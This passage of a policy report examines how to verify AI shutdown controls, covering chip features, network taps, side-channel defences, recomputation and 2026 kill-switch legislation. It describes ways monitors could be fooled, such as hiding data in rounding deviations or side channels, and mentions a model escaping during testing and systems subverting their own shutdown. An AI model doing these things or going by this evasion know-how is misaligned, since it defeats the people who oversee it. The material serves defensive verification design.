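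There may not be much time. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop controls inside chips, then four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work had begun in April 2026, enough would have been in use between late 2031 and early 2034. The plan also depends on a handful of companies making nearly all advanced chips, since governments can then require changes from just those companies. That leverage erodes by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one. The ratings come from one researcher's reading of published work, without a panel of experts, and secret projects may be further along.

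In the taxonomy, Ansari also argues that inspectors should aim for tamper-indicating rather than tamper-proof hardware. Ansari separates three kinds of adversary. Companies trying to avoid costs would mostly attack software, and existing protections can largely handle those attacks. Well-funded groups outside government could attack some chips physically. A state could defeat almost any single chip in a specialised laboratory, but attacking thousands this way would be implausibly expensive. If each attack leaves traces, inspectors can find them by taking chips apart. Ansari considers a flaw planted during design or manufacture a more serious threat from states, because it would affect a whole production run.

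Random sampling detects large violations more reliably than small ones. Suppose a host has altered 500 of its 10,000 chips and an examination always reveals the change. An inspector who examines 60 chips at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the host has altered only eight, roughly the number of GPUs in one AI server, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Sampling is therefore more likely to catch a host that alters the thousands of chips needed for a large training run than one that alters the few that may be enough to run a copy of a finished model.

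### The dispute over kill switches in chips

In the summer of 2025 the United States lifted export restrictions on Nvidia's H20, an AI chip sold in China. According to PC Gamer, China's Cyberspace Administration then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a back door. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the regulators were worried about "tracking and positioning" functions. The following week Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a reply in English and Chinese.

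NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that the company's chips contain any of the three and argues that they never should. NVIDIA says a built-in switch would be a single point of failure that hackers or hostile governments could find and use. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' confidence in it. Medical scanners and air traffic radar also use NVIDIA's GPUs, so a malicious shutdown could be dangerous. NVIDIA prefers software tools that customers know about and control.

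Petrie and Aarne had answered part of this four months earlier. Their design would be public, so the switch would not be secret, and several parties would have to agree to any change in its rules. O'Gara and colleagues add that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023. A rule could cover those chips and exempt scanners. O'Gara and colleagues also think manufacturers might benefit, because governments that could monitor how customers used AI chips might allow exports to more countries. They concede that governments might first demand extremely high confidence.

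The proponents' reply addresses concerns about secrecy and one-sided control better than concerns about mistakes. If the licence check has a flaw, every chip of that type has it, no matter how many governments signed the rules. Publishing the design helps honest researchers find the flaw, but it also helps attackers. Ansari also expects many countries to reject remote disablement on political grounds, because a few chip-producing states would have the power to switch off their computers.

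Much of Nvidia's argument does not apply to a cut-off in a single data centre, because the host knows about the relay and has agreed to it, and anyone who seizes control of it can shut down only that site. Reber's preference for tools under the customer's control is harder to reconcile with inspection, because a customer who can switch a tool off can do so before the inspector checks it.

### Chip security legislation and location tracking

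Congress has so far paid more attention to locating AI chips than to shutting them down. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips, to prevent smuggling to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and signals from the chips. "Attestation" here appears to mean a company's declaration, which is much weaker evidence than a signed report from a chip. Under the strictest option, a GPU would have to signal its location when it comes online.

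The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had said privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. In November the bill was one of three on chip security that senators might add to the annual defence bill.

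Without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It also created the post of compliance chief, who will report to chief executive Jensen Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). This is a considerable change from August 2025, when the company promoted optional tools, but it still involves no kill switch.

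EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their locations from server data and communication delays. The delay limits how far away a chip can be, since no signal travels faster than light. Light can travel about 300 kilometres and back in two milliseconds, so a chip that answers a message within that time is no farther away than that. Measuring delays from several servers in known places can narrow down the chip's location. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

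Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, and that CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. Such a check could show that a chip had left Malaysia for China, but not that it had moved from a building with a tested cut-off to a warehouse across town. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia is also adding physical on-site checks. A visitor with a list of serial numbers could establish which building a chip is in.

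## Network taps on an AI data centre

Two proposals from 2026 treat every chip in the data centre as untrusted and monitor the cables rather than rely on the chips' own reports. A model has to receive requests and send answers to be useful, so a trustworthy record of the traffic would let an inspector check what the model has been doing.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, MIRI working draft, mid-2026) describes the whole process, from copying the traffic to reporting a result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford, 2026) gives a design for the device that would sit on the data centre's connections to the outside world.

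Network taps copy traffic without interrupting it. Deutsche Börse already uses 60 of them in Frankfurt to record and timestamp stock exchange traffic. An AI data centre is a harder case because neither the host nor the inspector will trust a device that the other controls.

### From the cable to a result

The process in the MIRI draft has six steps:

1. An optical splitter, made of glass fibres fused together, sends a copy of the passing light to the tap. The tap calculates a hash for each group of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. It does not interpret the contents.
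2. Only the hashes go to the inspector. A second splitter gives the host a copy, and the host recalculates the hashes from its own record of the traffic to make sure that the tap has sent nothing extra.
3. The host stores the original traffic and lists what each range of hashes covers, such as an answer to a customer or a file download.
4. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random and sends the choice over a one-way link to a sealed room inside the data centre.
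5. The host supplies the matching traffic, the model and the settings it used. Three separate computer systems, one each for the host, the inspector and a third party, check that the traffic produces the recorded hashes. They then run the model again on the same requests.
6. The three systems compare their findings. If they agree, a short result in an agreed format leaves the room, and both sides receive it.

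As with a signed log, once the inspector has the hashes, the host cannot change the record without being detected. Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word). If the model answers one request with 120 tokens and the next with 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To answer a challenge on that hash, the host has to produce both requests, and the rerun has to generate exactly the same 150 tokens.

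Reruns need fast AI chips. To avoid having to trust these chips, Cankaya proposes that a simple device under the inspector's control send the chip the request but not the answer the host recorded. A rigged chip then cannot simply repeat that answer.

The hashes could also reveal secrets if they covered too little text. Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If a hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the inspector could calculate all 200,000 possible hashes and see which one matched. The Oxford paper recommends sending about ten tokens in each message or calculating each hash over 100 packets, either of which would make guessing impractical.

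### Costs and chances of detection

In the research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (last updated in April 2026), Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's external connections would cost less than 0.01 per cent as much as the data centre. Taps on the much faster links between the chips inside would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent and would probably have to record random samples of the traffic.

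Storing the traffic would cost more than the outside taps. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with 200 bytes of data per token. Outgoing traffic would then reach 40 gigabytes a second, or about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately high, since the host could compress the data and pack more tokens into each message.

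The inspector would need to recompute very little of this. If a fraction *p* of the work breaks the rules and every check of such work reveals it, *n* random checks have a 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of finding at least one violation. Cankaya uses this formula to work out what a clean set of checks would rule out:

| Random checks, all clean | Share of rule-breaking work ruled out with 95 per cent confidence |
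|---|---|
| 300 | More than about 1 per cent |
| 3,000 | More than about 0.1 per cent |
| 10,000 | More than about 0.03 per cent |

These percentages don't depend on the size of the data centre, but the number of violations that could go undetected does. The draft's reference fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers about 17 billion requests a day. With 10,000 checks, the inspector would examine one request in 1.7 million, and even if every check came back clean, there could still be about 5 million violations a day. Sampling at this rate would catch a company that had secretly replaced its approved model, but it would probably miss one agent that misbehaved for an hour.

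### Checking what a shutdown control covers

The inspector of a shutdown control wants to know whether the declared model is running with its monitor, and whether anything else is running beyond the control's reach. Recomputation directly tests whether the declared model is running, because a different model would be very unlikely to produce the same long answers token for token.

An inspector could check a software monitor in a similar way. The agreement could require the host to record the monitor's verdict on every answer, and the sealed room could rerun the approved monitor on a sample of those answers. If an engineer had raised the alert threshold, some recorded verdicts would not match the rerun, even if the threshold was in a file that chip attestation does not measure. The verdicts would have to cross a tap as the monitor produced them, because otherwise the host could switch the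 monitor off and fill in the verdicts later.

The inspector would look for undeclared work by checking for traffic that the declared work does not explain. A second model serving customers through the same cables would produce hashes that the host could not acceptably explain. If the inspector finds no such traffic and the cut-off covers every machine behind the taps, there is good evidence that no model at the site is serving outsiders beyond the cut-off's reach.

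The taps could also help time a shutdown. The Oxford design may hold packets for about 10 milliseconds, a negligible delay compared with the 35 seconds OpenAI gives for its Control Room. But a hash does not show what kind of traffic it covers, and a data centre sends maintenance data even when its models are idle. So the inspector would have to challenge the hashes made after the stop to confirm that none covered a model's output.

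Sampling reveals problems only after the event. If someone sent a one-terabyte model out through a tapped cable in the 40-gigabyte-a-second example, the copy would make up about 0.03 per cent of that day's traffic. An inspector who checked 1,000 equal slices of the traffic at random would have about a 25 per cent chance of hitting part of the copy, rising to about 94 per cent with 10,000 slices. By then the copy would already be running elsewhere, so the data centre would still need an immediate alarm or a limit on outgoing data.

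### Computing that the taps cannot see

Once that copy is on rented machines in another city, it sends nothing through the original site's taps. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared hardware from their design's scope. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at RAND, suggests tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory to their destruction, to prevent anyone from assembling a large hidden data centre. But the paper addresses the use of thousands of chips for several months, far more than running a copy of a finished model requires.

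Taps on the outside connections make it harder to get the results of hidden work out, but hidden computing can also continue behind them. The MIRI draft suggests an optional test in which the inspector fills a machine's spare memory with random data and then demands random pieces of it at short notice. A machine that also held a hidden model would not have room for all the data. The test would interrupt service, because filling the working memory of a pod (perhaps a few hundred chips) would take tens of minutes and filling its drives would take hours. Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a probe on the network could tell one server's memory from its neighbour's.

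### Signals that bypass the cables

A dishonest host might get information past the taps through side channels, which are physical routes outside the intended connection, such as radio, sound, power lines, cooling water or a hidden fibre. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes a way to limit these channels to a few kilobits a second rather than eliminate them. At 5 kilobits a second, sending a model with 70 billion parameters out of the building would take more than three years.

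The proposed defences surround each group of eight server racks. Metal enclosures and filters weaken any signal, jammers mask it with noise, and sensors monitor for it. Inspectors look for parts that have no legitimate purpose in a server. MIRI estimates that the defensive hardware would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 per group, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. Guards and inspections would add to the cost, and dismantling a sample of ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment. The estimate is based on three weeks of research, without a prototype.

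The plan assumes a "covert adversary", a host that will cheat only if it expects to avoid detection. This helps the inspector, because such a host has to get past every layer on every attempt. The assumption fails if the host is willing to leave the agreement openly, as North Korea and Iran were willing to end nuclear monitoring.

The kilobit limit is also better suited to preventing the theft of a model than to preventing its use. Five kilobits a second is about 600 characters a second, which is plenty for sending instructions to a hidden agent and receiving short replies. Cankaya and colleagues also see the remaining danger as hidden computing whose results are sent out slowly. They do not restrict incoming data, so instructions could arrive inside ordinary-looking requests.

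A sender could also hide outgoing messages in permitted traffic, either in packet fields that it can fill freely or by encoding them in the gaps between packets. The Oxford gateway overwrites these fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some of the replacement values have to be random for security reasons, so the host and the inspector generate them together. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can choose the result.

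### Who inspects the recomputing equipment

The sealed room is an information barrier, and both sides have to trust its equipment, as in warhead inspection. Cankaya avoids the need for a chip that both sides trust by having each side supply its own computers. The two sides jointly inspect only the simple parts that direct the data, such as glass splitters, one-way links and enclosures. If the inspector's system put a trade secret in its message, the message would differ from the host's and would not leave the room. If the host's system approved everything, its results would not match those of the inspector's system.

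The light that carries a message can also carry hidden signals, even when the message is correct. The host's equipment therefore converts each outgoing message into an electrical signal and back into light, and changes its timing. A splitter lets the inspector's system confirm that the host has not altered the message's content.

One small leak remains, because the inspector's system could give a wrong answer on purpose and the resulting disagreement would reveal one bit. The two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before someone investigates. The three systems also need different parts and software, because a shared flaw could let one attack defeat them all.

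The draft leaves several practical questions open, including who installs the equipment, how to power it securely, how to load programs into it, and whether every data centre should have its own room. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues prefer a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. A single site would be easier to guard than many, but the host would have to let sensitive data leave its premises, even if encrypted. A company with one or two large sites would probably find a sealed room of its own easier to accept.

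### Hardware error, software fault or evasion

A check can fail in three ways, which call for different responses. If the host cannot supply traffic that produces the recorded hash, it has failed the challenge outright. If the traffic matches the hash but the rerun gives a different answer, the host may have used another model or declared false settings, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the three systems disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

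Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling these causes apart the "attribution problem". A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a chip's memory, and checking software can misjudge an unusual case. The checks will not deter a host that can pass off every mismatch as a malfunction, but if the inspector treats every mismatch as cheating, false alarms will destroy the agreement. The draft cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

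Ordinary rounding is one source of mismatches. Because computers round their results, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. A machine that keeps three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round it to 101. AI chips do billions of such additions, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles together. A small difference can occasionally change a token, and every later token may then change too.

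The inspector could tolerate small deviations in the model's answers, but a dishonest host could use them to hide data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the host could still hide about 0.1 bits per token. Across 200,000 fully used GPUs, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Sealing the building against radio signals would achieve little while this route stayed open.

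A better solution is to make the rerun exact. The host would record the settings that affect rounding, and the rerun in the sealed room would repeat the additions in the same order. Cankaya has shown this with software that imitates the original chip's arithmetic for Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model. Imitating a chip in software is slow, and an expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* put the overhead for AI chips at around 10,000 times. Rerunning the work on the same type of chip would be much faster, and the simple device that withholds the answer would reduce the need to trust that chip.

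Hardware failures would continue even with exact arithmetic. The Oxford paper estimates, from Meta's records of training Llama 3, that 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected failures a day. A host could stage some failures and encode a message in the points where answers break off, though at the normal failure rate this would carry only about one kilobit a day. The inspector could look for sites with more failures than expected.

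Under the draft's approach to false alarms, engineers would first test the system to learn which ones are typical and what causes them. Before deployment, the host and the inspector would agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that would end by attributing a mismatch to error or malice. The draft does not specify the steps because they are partly a political matter.

The testing would give the inspector a baseline. Suppose it showed that honest hardware caused one mismatch in every 10,000 checks. An inspector who made 10,000 checks a day would get one false alarm a day on average, but five or more in a day only about once in nine months. The inspector would therefore usually need only to repeat the check after a single mismatch, but would have reason to look more closely after five in a day.

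### The forecasts of 2025 and the prototypes of 2026

Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. They reached this view despite the pessimistic assumptions that developers could train models across many small data centres and that better algorithms would quickly increase what a given amount of computing could do. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, which a treaty might have to cover.

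The agreements that they considered verifiable straight away mostly resemble older ones, such as sharing knowledge or pooling resources. Shutdown controls belong to harder categories:

| Type of agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
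| Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A rule that every data centre must keep a working cut-off falls mainly under the second row, but using the cut-off in a crisis falls under the third. Harack and colleagues thought monitoring devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work, whereas new mechanisms inside chips would take years. They said none of this would happen without political will.

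*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published the same month, gives no date. It describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs of computing
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

According to the paper, determined states could probably get around the first three layers until research makes substantial progress. Taps that captured all communication between chips would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around them. The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner, though their effectiveness is uncertain. They work best when a violation needs many participants. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, any of whom might have spoken up if the project had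 been forbidden. Disabling a shutdown control might take one engineer, so whistleblowers offer less protection here than against secret training. They could still help expose a large undeclared data centre, which needs builders, electricians and suppliers.

A year after the forecasts, the technical work was still at an early stage:

| Part of the system | Progress by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Taps on outside connections | Commercial products exist, but not for a host and an inspector who distrust each other |
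| Taps on links between chips | Amodo Design, an engineering company, was studying whether fast optical links can spare the light |
| Gateway device | A design and a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second |
| Exact recomputation | A proof of concept on one small model |
| Memory tests | First experiments |
| Side-channel defences | A design and a rough estimate of the cost of parts |

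The simulation ran at less than a thousandth of the 100 gigabits a second that a single data centre link can carry. This gap is less serious because researchers at Rice University had already built a similar gateway that runs at full speed on a programmable network switch. However, their version assumes that everyone trusts the switch's owner. Nobody had combined that speed with protection against both the host and the inspector, or had skilled attackers try to break a complete system.

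Cankaya also proposes a fallback in which the host would give a zero-knowledge proof that the declared model produced the recorded traffic, so the inspector's equipment would not handle secret data. Existing software takes about 13 minutes on one GPU to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. With 100 GPUs, a host could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to rule out a violation rate above 0.028 per cent of requests. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same assurance. These proofs do not yet reproduce a chip's rounding exactly, so they would leave the host some room to hide data in its answers.

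The 2025 forecast of a few years could therefore still prove right for rules on data centres. But it depended on a serious effort, and the work published in 2026 comes mostly from small teams that are asking for more engineers. A national regulator could start with a simpler system. If the law lets it choose the equipment and punish tampering, it may not need three rival computer systems or defences against a foreign intelligence service. Cankaya and colleagues say a first demonstration needs only one AI server, one gateway and one checking server, and would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

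## The shutdown rules proposed in California and Washington in 2026

A national regulator can use simpler equipment than a rival state would need, but only if the law lets it inspect that equipment and punish tampering. In the second half of 2026, lawmakers in Washington and officials in Sacramento proposed several rules for stopping AI systems. Most would let officials order a shutdown, but few would help them check beforehand whether it would work.

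The July incident at Hugging Face was the immediate cause of the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), also cites the Commerce Department's shutdown of two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department had to use an export law to do this, which the sponsors considered awkward.

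### What the AI Kill Switch Act would check

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, would have 90 days to issue a rule requiring these companies to maintain the ability to:

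- stop the system from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The word "maintain" helps an inspector, because a company that disables its control breaks the rule that day, even if nobody needs the control until a year later. But the bill sets no limit on how long a shutdown may take, and nothing in it is as precise as the 35 seconds that OpenAI has published for its Control Room. CISA would have 180 days to publish standards for shutting systems down, which is three months after the deadline for the rule, and companies would not have to follow them.

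The bill requires the government to verify a shutdown only after an emergency order:

1. The Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred and orders the company to take proportionate action, which may be a full shutdown.
2. The company preserves the model's weights and its telemetry, meaning the operating records that the system produces automatically. It also notifies users where practicable, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
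3. The Secretary verifies this through "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review".

Because of the "or", the Secretary could rely on the company's own telemetry and never send anyone to the site. The duty to preserve the telemetry also begins only with the order. Someone could have edited the records before then, and the Secretary would have nothing independent to check them against unless the company had been sending hashes to an outsider.

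Between emergencies, the bill requires no check that the control still works. The Secretary could open an investigation and subpoena documents and testimony, which should be enough to obtain the results of a company's last shutdown test. But the company would not have to run any tests, so it might have no results.

### Which failures a company would have to report

A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Covered incidents include sabotage of or interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and cases where an AI system hides its actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, and loss of control, which includes a system subverting its own shutdown mechanism.

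These definitions cover a rogue AI system better than they cover a dishonest or careless employee. Suppose an engineer disconnects a cut-off relay in March and nobody orders a shutdown until June. The company has broken its duty to maintain the control, but it would be hard to call the disconnection interference with an instruction that nobody had yet given, so the company could argue that it had nothing to report.

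The bill may also not cover the incident that prompted it. Covered incidents must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the OpenAI model escaped during a test. The sponsors clearly want to cover such cases, and the bill defines red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as taking place in a controlled environment. A model that has broken into another company is no longer in one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company's lawyers could argue that such an escape is excluded.

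The bill also leaves a gap in its coverage of copies of a model. In Colgan and colleagues' example, the mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model and runs it on rented machines. The firm would probably earn too little from the model for the bill to apply. The original developer would have to maintain a switch for its own systems, but the bill does not specify whether the switch must also reach the firm's copy.

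### Penalties and the 30-day repair period

The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for a violation, or up to $20 million a day for a violation of the emergency provisions. At the maximum emergency rate, defying an order for 25 days would cost the smallest company covered $500 million, as much as it earned from the system in a year.

The smaller fine is a weaker deterrent because it applies only if someone notices the violation. A company that left its shutdown control disabled for a year would risk a fine of up to $730 million, but if the chance of detection were only 1 per cent, the expected fine would be at most $7.3 million.

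The expected fine could be lower still, because a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of its discovery. A cut-off could fail in January, go unnoticed until July and return to service before the end of that month without a violation. The company also has less reason to test the cut-off, since the 30 days do not begin until someone discovers the fault.

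The exemption also applies to the emergency provisions. Read literally, it would excuse a company whose cut-off failed during an actual emergency, if a technical defect caused the failure and engineers fixed it within 30 days. A court might decide that Congress intended a narrower exemption.

Deliberately disabling a control is presumably not a technical defect, but the regulator would have to show that it was deliberate. The bill does not require a seal on the relay or a signed log of software changes, and without either, there might be little evidence one way or the other after a repair.

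A repair period is useful because companies that expect a fine for every fault may hide faults. Congress could keep it but require regular tests to limit how long a control stays broken. If a weekly test reliably caught the fault, a control could be out of action for at most 37 days before a violation began, with up to seven days until discovery and 30 for the repair. Congress could also require companies to report each repair. Under the present text, voluntary disclosure can reduce a fine, but a company that repairs a fault in time faces no fine, so it gains nothing by disclosing the fault.

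The AI Kill Switch Act has made little visible progress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of those 11 had reached the House floor. If the Act has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California's order and its new verifiers

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully and to hire an outside auditor every year. The yearly audit would have been a more regular check than anything in the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face criticised the bill, and opponents complained of "technically infeasible requirements". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

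Newsom returned to the idea after the July incident, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). On 18 September he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise him on changes to the law. One option was a kill switch for frontier models (the most advanced ones), with its efficacy "verified on an ongoing basis" by an independent verification organisation. Another was to place such organisations inside developers' laboratories for periodic audits.

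Of the official texts from 2026, this order comes closest to describing the inspection that a shutdown control needs. It describes a test of whether the switch works, carried out by someone other than the company. But the order only asked for advice on whether the options were feasible and likely to be effective, and it placed no duty on any developer.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that:

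- the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies
- companies undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment
- companies develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models
- the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- the state have power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

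The change from verifying a switch to verifying a protocol could matter because a protocol may be only a written plan, which a verifier could approve without ever stopping a model. The governor's list does not specify how often checks would take place, the time limit for a shutdown, or whether the checks would cover cut-offs owned by a data centre's landlord. Legislators would have to settle these details. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy group, nevertheless praised the full report for its detailed guidance on emergency shutdown powers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

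The likely inspectors, independent verification organisations, have a basis in law. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the act on these organisations became law on 9 September. The Government Operations Agency will designate organisations that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the measurements to use. The act gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to set up the system, but Newsom's order brought this forward, so the agency must publish its application requirements and criteria by 1 May 2027.

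Even on the faster schedule, an organisation that applied in May 2027 might not be ready to test anything until the second half of that year. Each organisation has to report annually to the agency and the legislature, but its first report isn't due until at least 12 months after its designation, so the first reports are unlikely before the middle of 2028.

The official summary of SB 813 also mentions no duty for a developer to give one of these organisations access. An early version of the bill offered an incentive. If someone sued the developer of a certified model for injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators removed that provision.

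*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53, California's existing law on frontier AI, as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while government bodies verify their claims. A company could apply this approach to its kill switch by publishing how the switch works and letting a verifier check it. Singer and colleagues argue that the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI, and the SB 813 timetable supports that view.

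Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on legislation when he takes office in January. Newsroom America quotes him as saying that trust comes from "verification, not pinky promises". A state law would also have to address equipment located in other states. California can regulate a developer with offices in San Francisco, but the model may run on servers in Virginia, and a verifier who can visit only the offices will not see the relays.

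### Evaluators inside the companies

By 4 December, members of Congress had proposed three broader bills on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California could add its own tests of shutdown controls.

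The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before a release, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act would guarantee these organisations embedded access, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

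| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who would check | What they would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House | Department of Homeland Security | Whether a company obeyed a shutdown order |
| California's recommendations | Awaiting legislation | Independent verifiers | Models at every stage, and shutdown protocols |
| SB 813 | Law; the state has yet to publish criteria for verifiers | Organisations designated by the state | AI risks in general |
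| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Models before internal or external use |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Independent verification organisations | Models before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill | Independent verification organisations inside companies | Advanced models |

None of the three federal bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, specifically provides for inspecting shutdown controls. An on-site evaluator might be able to ask for a demonstration, but the evaluations focus on testing a model's capabilities before release. A shutdown control can fail at any time afterwards because of a software update or a rewired cabinet, even if the model hasn't changed. The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which officials could perhaps interpret to include a working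 off-switch.

The timing of the SAFE AI Act is also a problem, because the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, most of the system would not be in place until September 2028. Until the evaluators arrived, the Secretary might have to order a halt without one on site to confirm that it happened.

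The White House may bring outsiders into AI companies sooner. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. How much this helps verify shutdown controls will depend on what the auditors' contracts let them test.

Some outside evaluators already work inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

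Each of OpenAI's assessors may test Control Room only if the scope it has agreed with the company allows it. METR's broader access at Anthropic should make it easier to examine software controls and monitoring, but would not automatically extend to a power cut-off in another company's data centre. The comparison with bank examiners also overstates how secure METR's access is, because METR is at Anthropic by agreement, whereas a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

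Outside scrutiny can add to a company's own risk assessment. In October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

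METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that the company withheld from the public version. An inspector relying on published documents would therefore have overrated the monitoring. METR's judgement covers monitoring controls, so it does not establish whether Anthropic could stop a model after an alarm.

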